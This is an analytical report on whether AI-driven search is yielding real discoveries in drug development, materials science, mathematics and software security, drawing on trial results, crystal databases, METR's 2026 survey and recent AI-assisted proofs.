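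GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, has also reached Phase 3. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Results from two trials of 786 people each should be available in late 2028 or early 2029.

Automated drug discovery has had many failures. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's REC-994 had disappointing results, Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after seeing a competitor's data, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Schrödinger halted its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, did not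 get past an early trial.

About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so these failures don't show that AI performs worse than people, but they do make it unlikely that AI has solved the problem of choosing drugs. Most of this record also concerns AI that is several years old. Zasocitinib dates from 2020, and every drug with Phase 2 results by 2026 must have been designed well before the current models existed. If a team used today's AI to design a drug in 18 months and its trials took the median ten years, approval would come around 2038. The results available in 2026 therefore can't show that current AI has failed in medicine, and there is even less evidence that it has succeeded.

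### Has AI opened new targets?

A better molecule for a known target can help many patients, but it comes from a part of biology that chemists were already searching. To widen the range of possible discoveries, AI has to find mechanisms that nobody had thought to try, and most companies are not using it for that. Roland reports that the largest share of AI programmes in IQVIA's comparison designed molecules, typically against known targets. A smaller share used AI to find targets, and only a handful did both. Drug companies' 2025 deals were also mostly for discovery work, especially on small molecules.

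Scannell's essay suggests a reason. A company can patent a new molecule and keep the profits. If it pays for a better model of a disease, or proves in early trials that a new mechanism works, its competitors can use that knowledge for free. In 2018 there were about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, though nearly everyone involved thought the disease models behind them were inadequate. AI makes molecules even cheaper, so it could easily strengthen the habit of investing in them rather than in better models or tests of new mechanisms.

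Rentosertib is the best candidate for an exception. A lead investigator in its trials says that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If the Phase 3 trial succeeds, AI will have helped find at least one new way to treat a disease. AI can also lead researchers to approaches that fail, as it did with Verge's ALS drug, and two cases are far too few to estimate how often each outcome will occur.

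Researchers already have more targets than they can afford to test in people, so a longer list would not be enough. They need to know which targets matter. An AI system that could identify those would raise the Phase 2 success rate, but that rate has not changed so far.

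## What has automated search returned in materials science?

Materials science seems easier to search automatically than medicine, because a laboratory can often make and measure a new crystal within days, without patients or a regulator's approval. Researchers have used computers to propose millions of crystals that seem stable. Laboratories have made only a small fraction of them, and turning a crystal into a product takes much longer than making it.

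### What a stability score measures

There are about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements out of 80, and about 24 million ways to choose five. Each choice allows many proportions and many arrangements of the atoms. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main record of known crystals, has only about 200,000 entries.

Most possible compounds would break down into other compounds. To predict which ones would last, researchers calculate a candidate's energy with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. They compare it with the lowest energy that a mixture of other compounds could have with the same elements in the same proportions. Together, these lowest energies form a boundary called the convex hull.

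Suppose that the elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and that the known compound AB has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB with some A left over, and half of them would then be in each:

½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5 eV per atom

If A₃B has an energy of −0.45 eV, it is 0.05 eV above the hull and will tend to break up. At −0.55 eV, it is stable and becomes part of the hull against which later candidates are compared.

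The score therefore depends on which competitors people know about. It also applies at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the compound. Researchers still have to work that out, confirm what they made, measure its properties, and show that it survives in use and that a factory can make it cheaply enough. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on AI and new materials, puts the usual time from laboratory discovery to engineering use at 10 to 20 years. The US government set out in 2011 to cut that time by more than half, but Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, says in the article that the world has still not generally managed it.

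### GNoME

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced a very large set of predictions from GNoME, a group of neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe generating more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. They used the networks to select promising ones, checked these with density functional theory, and retrained the networks on the results. The share of selected structures that passed the check, which they call the hit rate, rose from under 6% in the first round to over 80% after six rounds. However, passing this check is a much lower bar than being useful.

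"Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" reported 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the new crystals were also compared with one another, only 381,000 were on the convex hull, the set of materials predicted not to decompose into lower-energy combinations of others. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 older materials that had been considered stable.

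Some of GNoME's predictions were clearly right. It started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and other scientists later independently made 736 of the crystals it predicted. But nobody tried to make most of the others, so this number doesn't show what share of the predicted crystals chemists could make.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten of the stable structures at random, and all ten matched structure types of known crystals. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which make them impractical for most products.

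Many entries also depend on an unlikely arrangement of atoms. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly occupy the same sites at random, which chemists call disorder. The calculations ignore the effect of heat, which favours disorder, and give each element its own sites, so a familiar crystal with a mixture of metals can appear in the list as a new compound. Terbium and samarium are lanthanides, a family of 15 similar metals, 14 of which are not dangerously radioactive. Replacing one lanthanide in a known crystal with each possible pair of those 14 gives 91 "new" compounds, even before anyone varies the proportions.

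How much of GNoME's list is new depends on the definition of "new". Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, merged 55 databases into one with 14.6 million distinct crystals, about 357,000 of them from databases of experimental structures. Only 3.3% of GNoME's crystals matched another entry atom for atom, and 91% had a chemical composition not on record. But 55% failed the broadest test, which also rejects a crystal if a known one has the same symmetry and the same pattern of proportions. Song and colleagues note that this test can reject crystals that are different. GNoME seems to have added many new compositions, often as variations on known patterns.

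The stability scores are also somewhat uncertain. GNoME's public list has grown to 554,054 entries. DeepMind has separately used a more demanding method to recalculate results for 139,541 GNoME crystals, most of them on that list, and released them. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) reports that 13% of these crystals are unstable by the second method, ranging from 4% for one group of metal alloys to 31% for one group of oxides. These percentages come from comparing two calculations, so they don't measure how many of the crystals would fail in a laboratory.

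### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to make compounds as quickly as computers could predict them. Robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. Software generates recipes based on published ones, and if less than half of the product is the target compound, it generates another recipe.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Two more followed with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds, which the software had misidentified as the ordered target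 compounds. In other cases, known compounds fit the X-ray data better than the target did.

In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the platform and "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 compounds and judged the results for four others inconclusive. They also removed one target because it had been in the training data, leaving a corrected result of 36 out of 57. They count a disordered version of a target as a success, which is reasonable for a test of robotic chemistry but not for a claim of discovery. A few of the compounds may still be new in a narrow sense. Song and colleagues found no experimental record of 36 of the 58 original target compositions, even when they included disordered crystals, but databases miss many compounds that people have made.

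Chemists learned more from the A-Lab about the difficulty of making materials than about new materials. Only 30% of its 353 recipes worked. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Targets with better stability scores were not clearly easier to make, but all 57 were on the convex hull or very close to it, so this was a weak test of whether the scores are useful.

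The A-Lab's robots attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, one A-Lab would need about 311 years to attempt all 381,000 GNoME crystals, but a thousand of them would need less than four months. Money could therefore largely remove the bottleneck in making simple powders. Many of the GNoME compounds would need other methods, though, because the A-Lab chose only targets that are stable in air.

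### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with a requested property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) checked 1,024 of MatterGen's structures. They counted a structure as stable if it was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. About 75% met that threshold, but only 3% were below the hull.

Zeni and colleagues also measured how soon MatterGen began to produce duplicates. The first thousand structures were all different, and 52% were still unique after ten million. The decline is a kind of saturation, but only of MatterGen's output, and a different model could generate crystals that MatterGen never would.

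The MatterGen team made and measured only one of the model's designs, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They tested its bulk modulus, or resistance to being squeezed from all sides. Microsoft's *MatterGen* page gives the target as 200 gigapascals (GPa) and the measured value as 169. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), Mikkel Juelsholt showed that the sample closely matched a compound that chemists first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, so the team's sample was slightly worse than an existing material.

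One sample is very little evidence about a model that can produce millions of structures. MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 already experimentally verified crystals that weren't in its training data. This is better evidence that chemists could make many of its suggestions, though it doesn't show that the suggestions would be useful.

### Self-driving laboratories and newer searches

A self-driving laboratory uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. In autumn 2026, the University of Nottingham (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*) and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (Bauer, 2026, *Self-Driving Lab Speeds Up Materials Development*) both announced new ones. Investors have also put $300M into Periodic Labs, a start-up that plans to collect its own experimental data, including the failures that scientists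 rarely publish (Maginative, *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*). Data on failed recipes could be very valuable, since Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI has not transformed this field as it has images and language mainly because data are scarce and synthesis is complex.

AI can already save researchers time when they know which material they want to make. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026), a Chinese profile of the Duke University engineer Haozhe Wang, describes an attempt to grow a semiconductor only a few atoms thick. Wang's students expected months of trial and error. The group gave an AI system the published recipes and the details of their equipment, and the settings it chose worked on the first furnace run. This is a single success, and people took part throughout.

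General-purpose language models have also begun to search for materials. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether they can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers need to stack memory on top of processors. The seven models tested averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 candidates per run that passed the calculations. Only one candidate, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible recipe. Discovered Materials is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

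The largest recent search was for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. 詹 reports that in July 2026 an AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals and predicted that 68,000 could be superconductors. If one in a hundred of those really were, laboratories might have to test tens of thousands of samples to find the 680.

The physicist Konstantin Novoselov, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on graphene, says in the same article that he has seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of very active AI research on materials. A professor at Northwestern University is more positive and says that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take between six months and three years. Both could be right, because engineers can use AI to balance strength, cost and corrosion resistance in a familiar family of alloys without making a major breakthrough.

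### The 44% result

A paper released in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed for about six months to provide direct evidence that AI-designed materials were leading to products. The paper was about a US company with more than a thousand researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study*, it claimed that teams with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without one.

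In May 2025, MIT disowned the paper after an internal review. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both thanked in the paper, say in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* that they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Before MIT disowned the paper, the European Central Bank, the US Congressional Research Service, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* had cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

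People had cited the paper as evidence that AI was already making industrial research more productive, and that the gains reached patents and products. For materials, that claim now needs other evidence. GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen don't provide it, because none of them compared similar teams with and without AI. The paper's figures can't support any conclusion, including the opposite one. The fall from 44% to 17%, for example, is not evidence that extra materials rarely become products.

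### From candidates to products

The table shows how far the main searches have got. It includes Song and colleagues because they also searched their merged database for crystals that might have valuable properties nobody had recorded.

| Search | Candidates | Made | Useful property confirmed | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 on the hull | 736, independently by others | none reported by the project | none reported |
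| A-Lab | 57 targets | 36 | not part of the test | none reported |
| MatterGen | over 5 million unique structures | 1 | 1 measured, below a known compound | none reported |
| Song and colleagues | 62,473 for four uses | evidence for 580 | at least 1, measured earlier by others | none reported for these uses |

The share of GNoME's crystals that can exist is unknown, and dividing 736 by 381,000 to get 0.2% does not estimate it. The A-Lab made 63% of its targets, although these were easier than average. To find the true rate, chemists would have to try to make a random sample of the list. Testing the resulting crystals would then show what share are useful. The empty last column is also weak evidence of failure, because with the usual delay of 10 to 20 years, a crystal from 2023 would reach the market between 2033 and 2043.

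So the drop from each stage to the next mostly reflects how much has gone untested, not saturation. Even among crystals already in databases, people have recorded or calculated only 4.5% of the property values that Song and colleagues looked for. One of their 580 candidates, a compound of rhenium and nitrogen, has a measured bulk modulus of 428 GPa, but none of the 55 databases listed it. The problem is similar for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases. In 詹's article, the German chemist Jürgen Caro points out that more than 100,000 already exist and that the important task is making them withstand moisture and impurities.

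A longer list helps little without a good way to choose from it. Song and colleagues looked for solids that conduct lithium ions, which could make better batteries, by calculating a simple score for how easily the ions move. Among 48 crystals, the score's correlation with conductivity measured in the laboratory was −0.03, practically zero. Screening a million more crystals with that score would be no better than picking at random, just as a mouse model that doesn't predict how treatments work in people would be useless for choosing drugs.

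Predictions of stiffness are much better, and the search for stiff materials may be close to a ceiling. Song and colleagues used the same model to rank MatterGen's designs and 13.5 million database crystals with no recorded bulk modulus, then checked the top-ranked candidates from each group with density functional theory. All 98 MatterGen designs checked were stable and had a bulk modulus of at least 250 GPa, compared with 55 of the 94 database crystals. But the best design reached only 401 GPa, below the best database crystal at 440 GPa.

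Every successful MatterGen design contained osmium, a metal whose bulk modulus is around 400 GPa. Most of the successful database crystals were forms of carbon, and diamond's bulk modulus is about 440 GPa. So two very large searches led back to the elements in two of the stiffest known materials. MatterGen's result is partly due to the request for 400 GPa, and a ranking model trained on known crystals could miss a material unlike them. Still, if diamond is close to the limit, another ten million candidates would hardly improve the record for stiffness, though they could include a crystal that is almost as stiff and much cheaper, or one that superconducts at a higher temperature.

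## What has automated search returned in mathematics and software?

A computer can verify a mathematical proof in hours and time a new program in seconds, while testing a new material or drug can require growing crystals or recruiting patients. If automated search were close to using up the discoveries in some field, we would probably notice it in mathematics and software long before medicine or materials.

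In August 2026, METR examined public records of discoveries for signs that their pace had changed around January of that year. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in optimisation, the work of making a known procedure faster or better. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain. The survey covers only public discoveries, and METR thinks AI companies may well be making others they don't disclose.

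### Flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to take over a program or steal data. METR's records include cURL, a tool that transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL, which encrypts it. The fourth column of the table compares the 2026 pace with that of 2025.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Change in pace | Marked as found with AI in 2026 |
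|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold | 26 |

The US government's database of vulnerabilities in all software had also matched its 2025 total by early August.

Many, but not all, of the new flaws were minor. cURL's developers rated two of their nine flaws in 2025 and 14 of their 36 in 2026 as more than low severity. AI-marked flaws were more often minor than the rest. METR cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attacks can follow a disclosure by months or years, so that gap may close.

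AI clearly found many of the extra flaws in cURL and OpenSSL. At Firefox and Microsoft, most of the additional flaws aren't labeled as found by AI. Some finders may have used AI without mentioning it, and others may have searched harder because they feared what attackers would do with AI. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of access to one of its models for finding and fixing flaws. People found flaws much faster, but nobody has published the total effort, so we don't know how many they found per dollar.

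### Mathematics up to August

Mathematicians posted 743 new papers on combinatorics in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. METR therefore also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had compiled before AI could solve any of them.

One such list, by the mathematician Ben Green, contains 100 problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, two more were solved, along with half of another. AI contributed to one of the two and to the half. At the old rate, there was about an 11% chance of three or more solutions in that time, so these results are only weak evidence of an acceleration.

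Progress on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry had slowed since 2010, and nobody had solved any of them with AI. Solutions to the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős came faster in 2026, and many were credited to AI. But the pace had already increased in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain, and the solution dates are unreliable.

### Seven optimisation records

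METR found no clear change of pace in any of the seven optimisation records it followed.

| Record | What people try to improve | Recent progress | Contribution credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | one 0.6% speed gain |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent in the number of steps | 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | none |
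| Gurobi | Speed of a program that solves planning problems | 0.6% to 13% a year, 2022–2025 | none |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of planning problems | busiest around the start of 2020 | none stated |
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | regular records since September 2025 | five records |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | latest accepted record about 23% faster | that record |
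| Hutter Prize | Compression of a large piece of Wikipedia | none since October 2023 | none |

Some of these could hardly have shown an acceleration by August, because Gurobi's developers release one new version a year and mathematicians have improved the matrix multiplication exponent only six times since 2010. The Stockfish result is more informative, because a third party runs 20,000 games between each new version and the same older version. But AI companies may have put little effort into improving Stockfish, in which case its steady progress is weak evidence of what they could do.

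METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", because in January researchers using a simple AI system had improved the best known results on all five problems they tried, at trivial cost. It suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be worse at optimisation, or that companies may hide their best algorithms. The tasks also differ in a way that matters in Kortum's search model, since an improvement to Stockfish has to beat the result of more than a decade of work, whereas a flaw only has to be one that nobody has reported.

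Matrix multiplication is an example of slow progress far from a known limit. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each with n rows, takes about n³ steps by the school method. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.81 by 1969 and to 2.38 by 1990, but since 2010 they have lowered it by only 0.0024. The exponent can't fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Either the remaining improvements are extremely hard to find or there is an undiscovered limit well above 2, and we can't tell which from the record so far.

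### The autumn proofs

When METR conducted its survey, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize. By late November, AI had helped solve two more.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, because a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity in a finite time. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours at a cost of millions of dollars.

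On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its subscription for heavy users.

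One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all have a coordinate, called the real part, of exactly 1/2. These points determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the real part lay between 0 and 1 but had ruled out only narrow regions near those limits. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, never below 1/8.

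Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

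Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Checking used to be a serious bottleneck. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean. AI did it in 17 hours. Comparing these figures slightly overstates the saving, because the first counts hours of labor and the second counts elapsed time, but the saving was still enormous.

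### Tiny gains and proven ceilings

An AI discovery in October showed that two standard computer science problems can be solved faster than many researchers believed possible. In 3SUM, a program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. In all-pairs shortest paths, it has to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had barely improved on either method. Computer scientists had hypothesized that nobody could lower the exponents at all, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

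Claude found an algorithm that lowers the running-time exponents for both 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the algorithm, giving exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network, which a program can answer by multiplying two long, thin grids of numbers. Ordinary methods compute every entry of the product, though only a small share of them matter. Claude took a multiplication method from 1982 and skipped the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed. Claude therefore succeeded by combining ideas that had been available for more than 40 years, much as theories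 of recombination describe.

The gain in speed is almost nothing. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring any extra work the new method needs. To halve the number of steps, the list would need to hold:

2^(1/0.0008) = 2^1250 ≈ 10^376 numbers

The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so the discovery would hardly affect a measure of useful technology, though it would be a major advance in mathematical knowledge. It disproved several hypotheses at once and led to faster methods for many related problems. Nobody knows how far the exponents can fall, but the exponent for 3SUM can't go below 1 because a program has to read the list.

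In late November, AI proved that a different limit does exist, one that no amount of research can overcome. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement open since the late 1970s. It means that any method that uses only additions and multiplications to compute the permanent, a number defined from a grid of other numbers, needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

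In the same week, AI found a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, the task of choosing the best plan when all the costs and limits are simple sums. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, explained in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that it is the first efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. This settles one of the field's biggest open questions, but a guarantee about the number of steps does not necessarily make programs faster, so the result does not by itself change the conclusions METR drew from solvers such as Gurobi.

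### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why AI agents would make real discoveries and then stall. It compares research to picking apples. A robot picks quickly but cannot reach above a height h, while people can reach every apple but pick slowly. If the apples are spread evenly between heights 0 and 1, h is also the share within the robot's reach.

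Let x be spending on agents and y spending on people, and let a and p be the rates at which each finds the apples within its reach. The share of apples left on the tree is then:

share left = h · e^(−a·x − p·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−p·y)

The first term is the low apples, which both agents and people pick. The second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose that h is 0.5, a is 1 and p is 0.1. Agents begin by picking low apples at a rate of 0.5 per unit of spending, five times the human rate of 0.1. As the low apples run out, agents become less productive, and spending should switch to people when the two returns are equal. This happens after:

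x = ln(0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units

By then, one-ninth of the low apples and all the high ones are left, about 56% of the total. People working alone would have needed about 5.9 units to get that far. From this point, people pick at the same proportional rate as they would have without the agents, so the agents have produced a one-time jump in progress but no lasting acceleration.

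A stronger model then brings another jump. The table assumes that each new model can reach half of what the previous one could not, and that its developers release it as soon as the previous model stops producing worthwhile results.

| Model | Share within reach (h) | Left before | Left after | Spending on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 100% | 56% | 2.2 |
| Second | 75% | 56% | 28% | 2.4 |
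| Third | 87.5% | 28% | 14% | 2.4 |

Three models clear 86% of the tree for 7 units, while people alone would need almost 20. If the releases came close together, an observer would see fast, fairly steady progress instead of separate jumps. If they stopped after the first model, progress would slow sharply with more than half the apples still on the tree. For agents, r falls towards zero as they approach h, but that limit is set by the model, not the field.

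The evidence available in April, when Cunningham and Shetty wrote, fitted this quite well. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, left an agent to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In the nanoGPT contest, people and AI had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. The average record cut it by about 4.4%, while the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe cut it by about 1% each. Improvements tend to shrink as a contest goes on, so this comparison makes AI look worse than it should.

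From a loose reading of such cases, they judged that agents could make as much progress on a well-studied problem as a professional could in a week to a month, and that adding more agents beyond that point helped little. They also considered agents whose discoveries make the next model able to make harder discoveries, a feedback loop found in models of explosive growth.

### How quickly is h rising?

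In February 2026, AI systems had mixed results on ten research-level problems that mathematicians had set as a test (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Scientific American, 2026) covered the next set of problems in June. Five months later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. If solving research problems reflects ability, AI's abilities grew very quickly.

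OpenAI's success rates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In August its Astra model solved ten major problems, and the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown did confirm that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. In October a stronger model produced results on 9% of about 4,000 problems, and full solutions to about 6%. If the two lists were equally hard, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, the share of problems its models could solve grew several times over in two months.

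These jumps came with new AI models, as the apple-picking model predicts. But they came so close together that we can't tell whether progress stalled between them.

Spending is harder to fit into the model, because if agents quickly clear everything within reach, paying for more of them should soon be a waste. OpenAI's October results needed only a few hours of computing each, yet its agents' solution to Navier–Stokes in September cost thousands of times more. At least some problems seem to be out of reach for a cheap attempt but within reach for an expensive one, so h depends on the budget as well as the AI model. But according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company ran its agents on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one.

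Another reason the Riemann proof fits Cunningham and Shetty's model less well is that Alpöge guided the agents. By his own account, he started with an easier version of the problem and led the search to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key idea near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that AI also makes people more productive, but their model leaves this out. A person and an AI system working together may make discoveries that neither could make alone.

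The model also risks being circular, because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that is easy for the agent. Anyone can then explain a surprising proof by saying that h must have risen. The model makes a real prediction only when the AI system stays the same. In that case, each further round of spending on the same problems should produce fewer results.

### Looking for depletion

Testing that prediction would require running one model repeatedly on a fixed list of problems and counting the solutions per unit of computing. A fall in that rate would show that the model was nearing the limit of what it could solve. Running a stronger model on the same list could then show whether the list was also running out of solvable problems. If the stronger model solved many more for the same money, the old model's limits had caused most of the decline.

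A test from Epoch AI could supply some of this evidence. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and gives each new system four attempts at each one, with up to a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of output per attempt. Because the budget is fixed, an increase in problems solved from one system to the next would be a fairly clean measure of improved ability. Measuring depletion would also require giving the same system larger budgets.

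The October release gives only a single point on such a curve. OpenAI's figure of three hours is an average for each published result. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, the true cost was about 32 hours per result:

4,000 attempts × 3 hours ÷ 372 results ≈ 32 hours

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost $100 to $1,000, so each result would have cost about $1,000 to $11,000, which is cheap for a research paper. A second run on the roughly 3,600 remaining problems would be much more informative. Twice the cost per result would mean that the easy problems were running out for that model, while about the same cost would mean that the first run had missed many solvable problems by chance.

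Anyone can count the problems left on a list, which isn't possible for the discoveries left in a field of technology. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that by the end of 2026 AI would have solved about 99% of the questions mathematicians were then asking. In October OpenAI's model left more than 90% of its list without a published result. Tao gave similar proportions for the Erdős problems earlier in the year, with about 50 solved with AI and about 600 still unsolved. Lists of open problems are therefore not close to exhaustion, though this could change quickly if another model improves on October's by as much as October's improved on August's.

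The best hint of depletion in optimisation comes from the nanoGPT contest. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had used a lot of computing power on it with "not much coming out of it yet". The apple-picking model predicts this for a problem that people have already worked on intensively, but Tworek gave no figures.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a piece of software, but two independent searches of the same code could provide an estimate. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there were about 100 in total, and about 30 remain undiscovered. Two AI systems with similar training would tend to find the same flaws, so the estimate would be too low and could make a program look much safer than it was.

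Public counts of software flaws do not yet show depletion. cURL and OpenSSL are old programs that many experts had already examined, yet searchers found flaws in them several times faster in 2026 than in 2025. A fall in the counts would also be hard to interpret, because developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, and searchers may leave a program for targets that look easier. To see depletion clearly, someone would have to search one fixed version of a program repeatedly with the same system and publish what each search cost.

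### Can mathematics run out of questions?

No search can settle every question in mathematics. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. However capable an AI system becomes, its methods will fail to settle some of these equations. The supply of questions is therefore endless, but people may not care about the answers. Hanson expected most new theorems to add little value.

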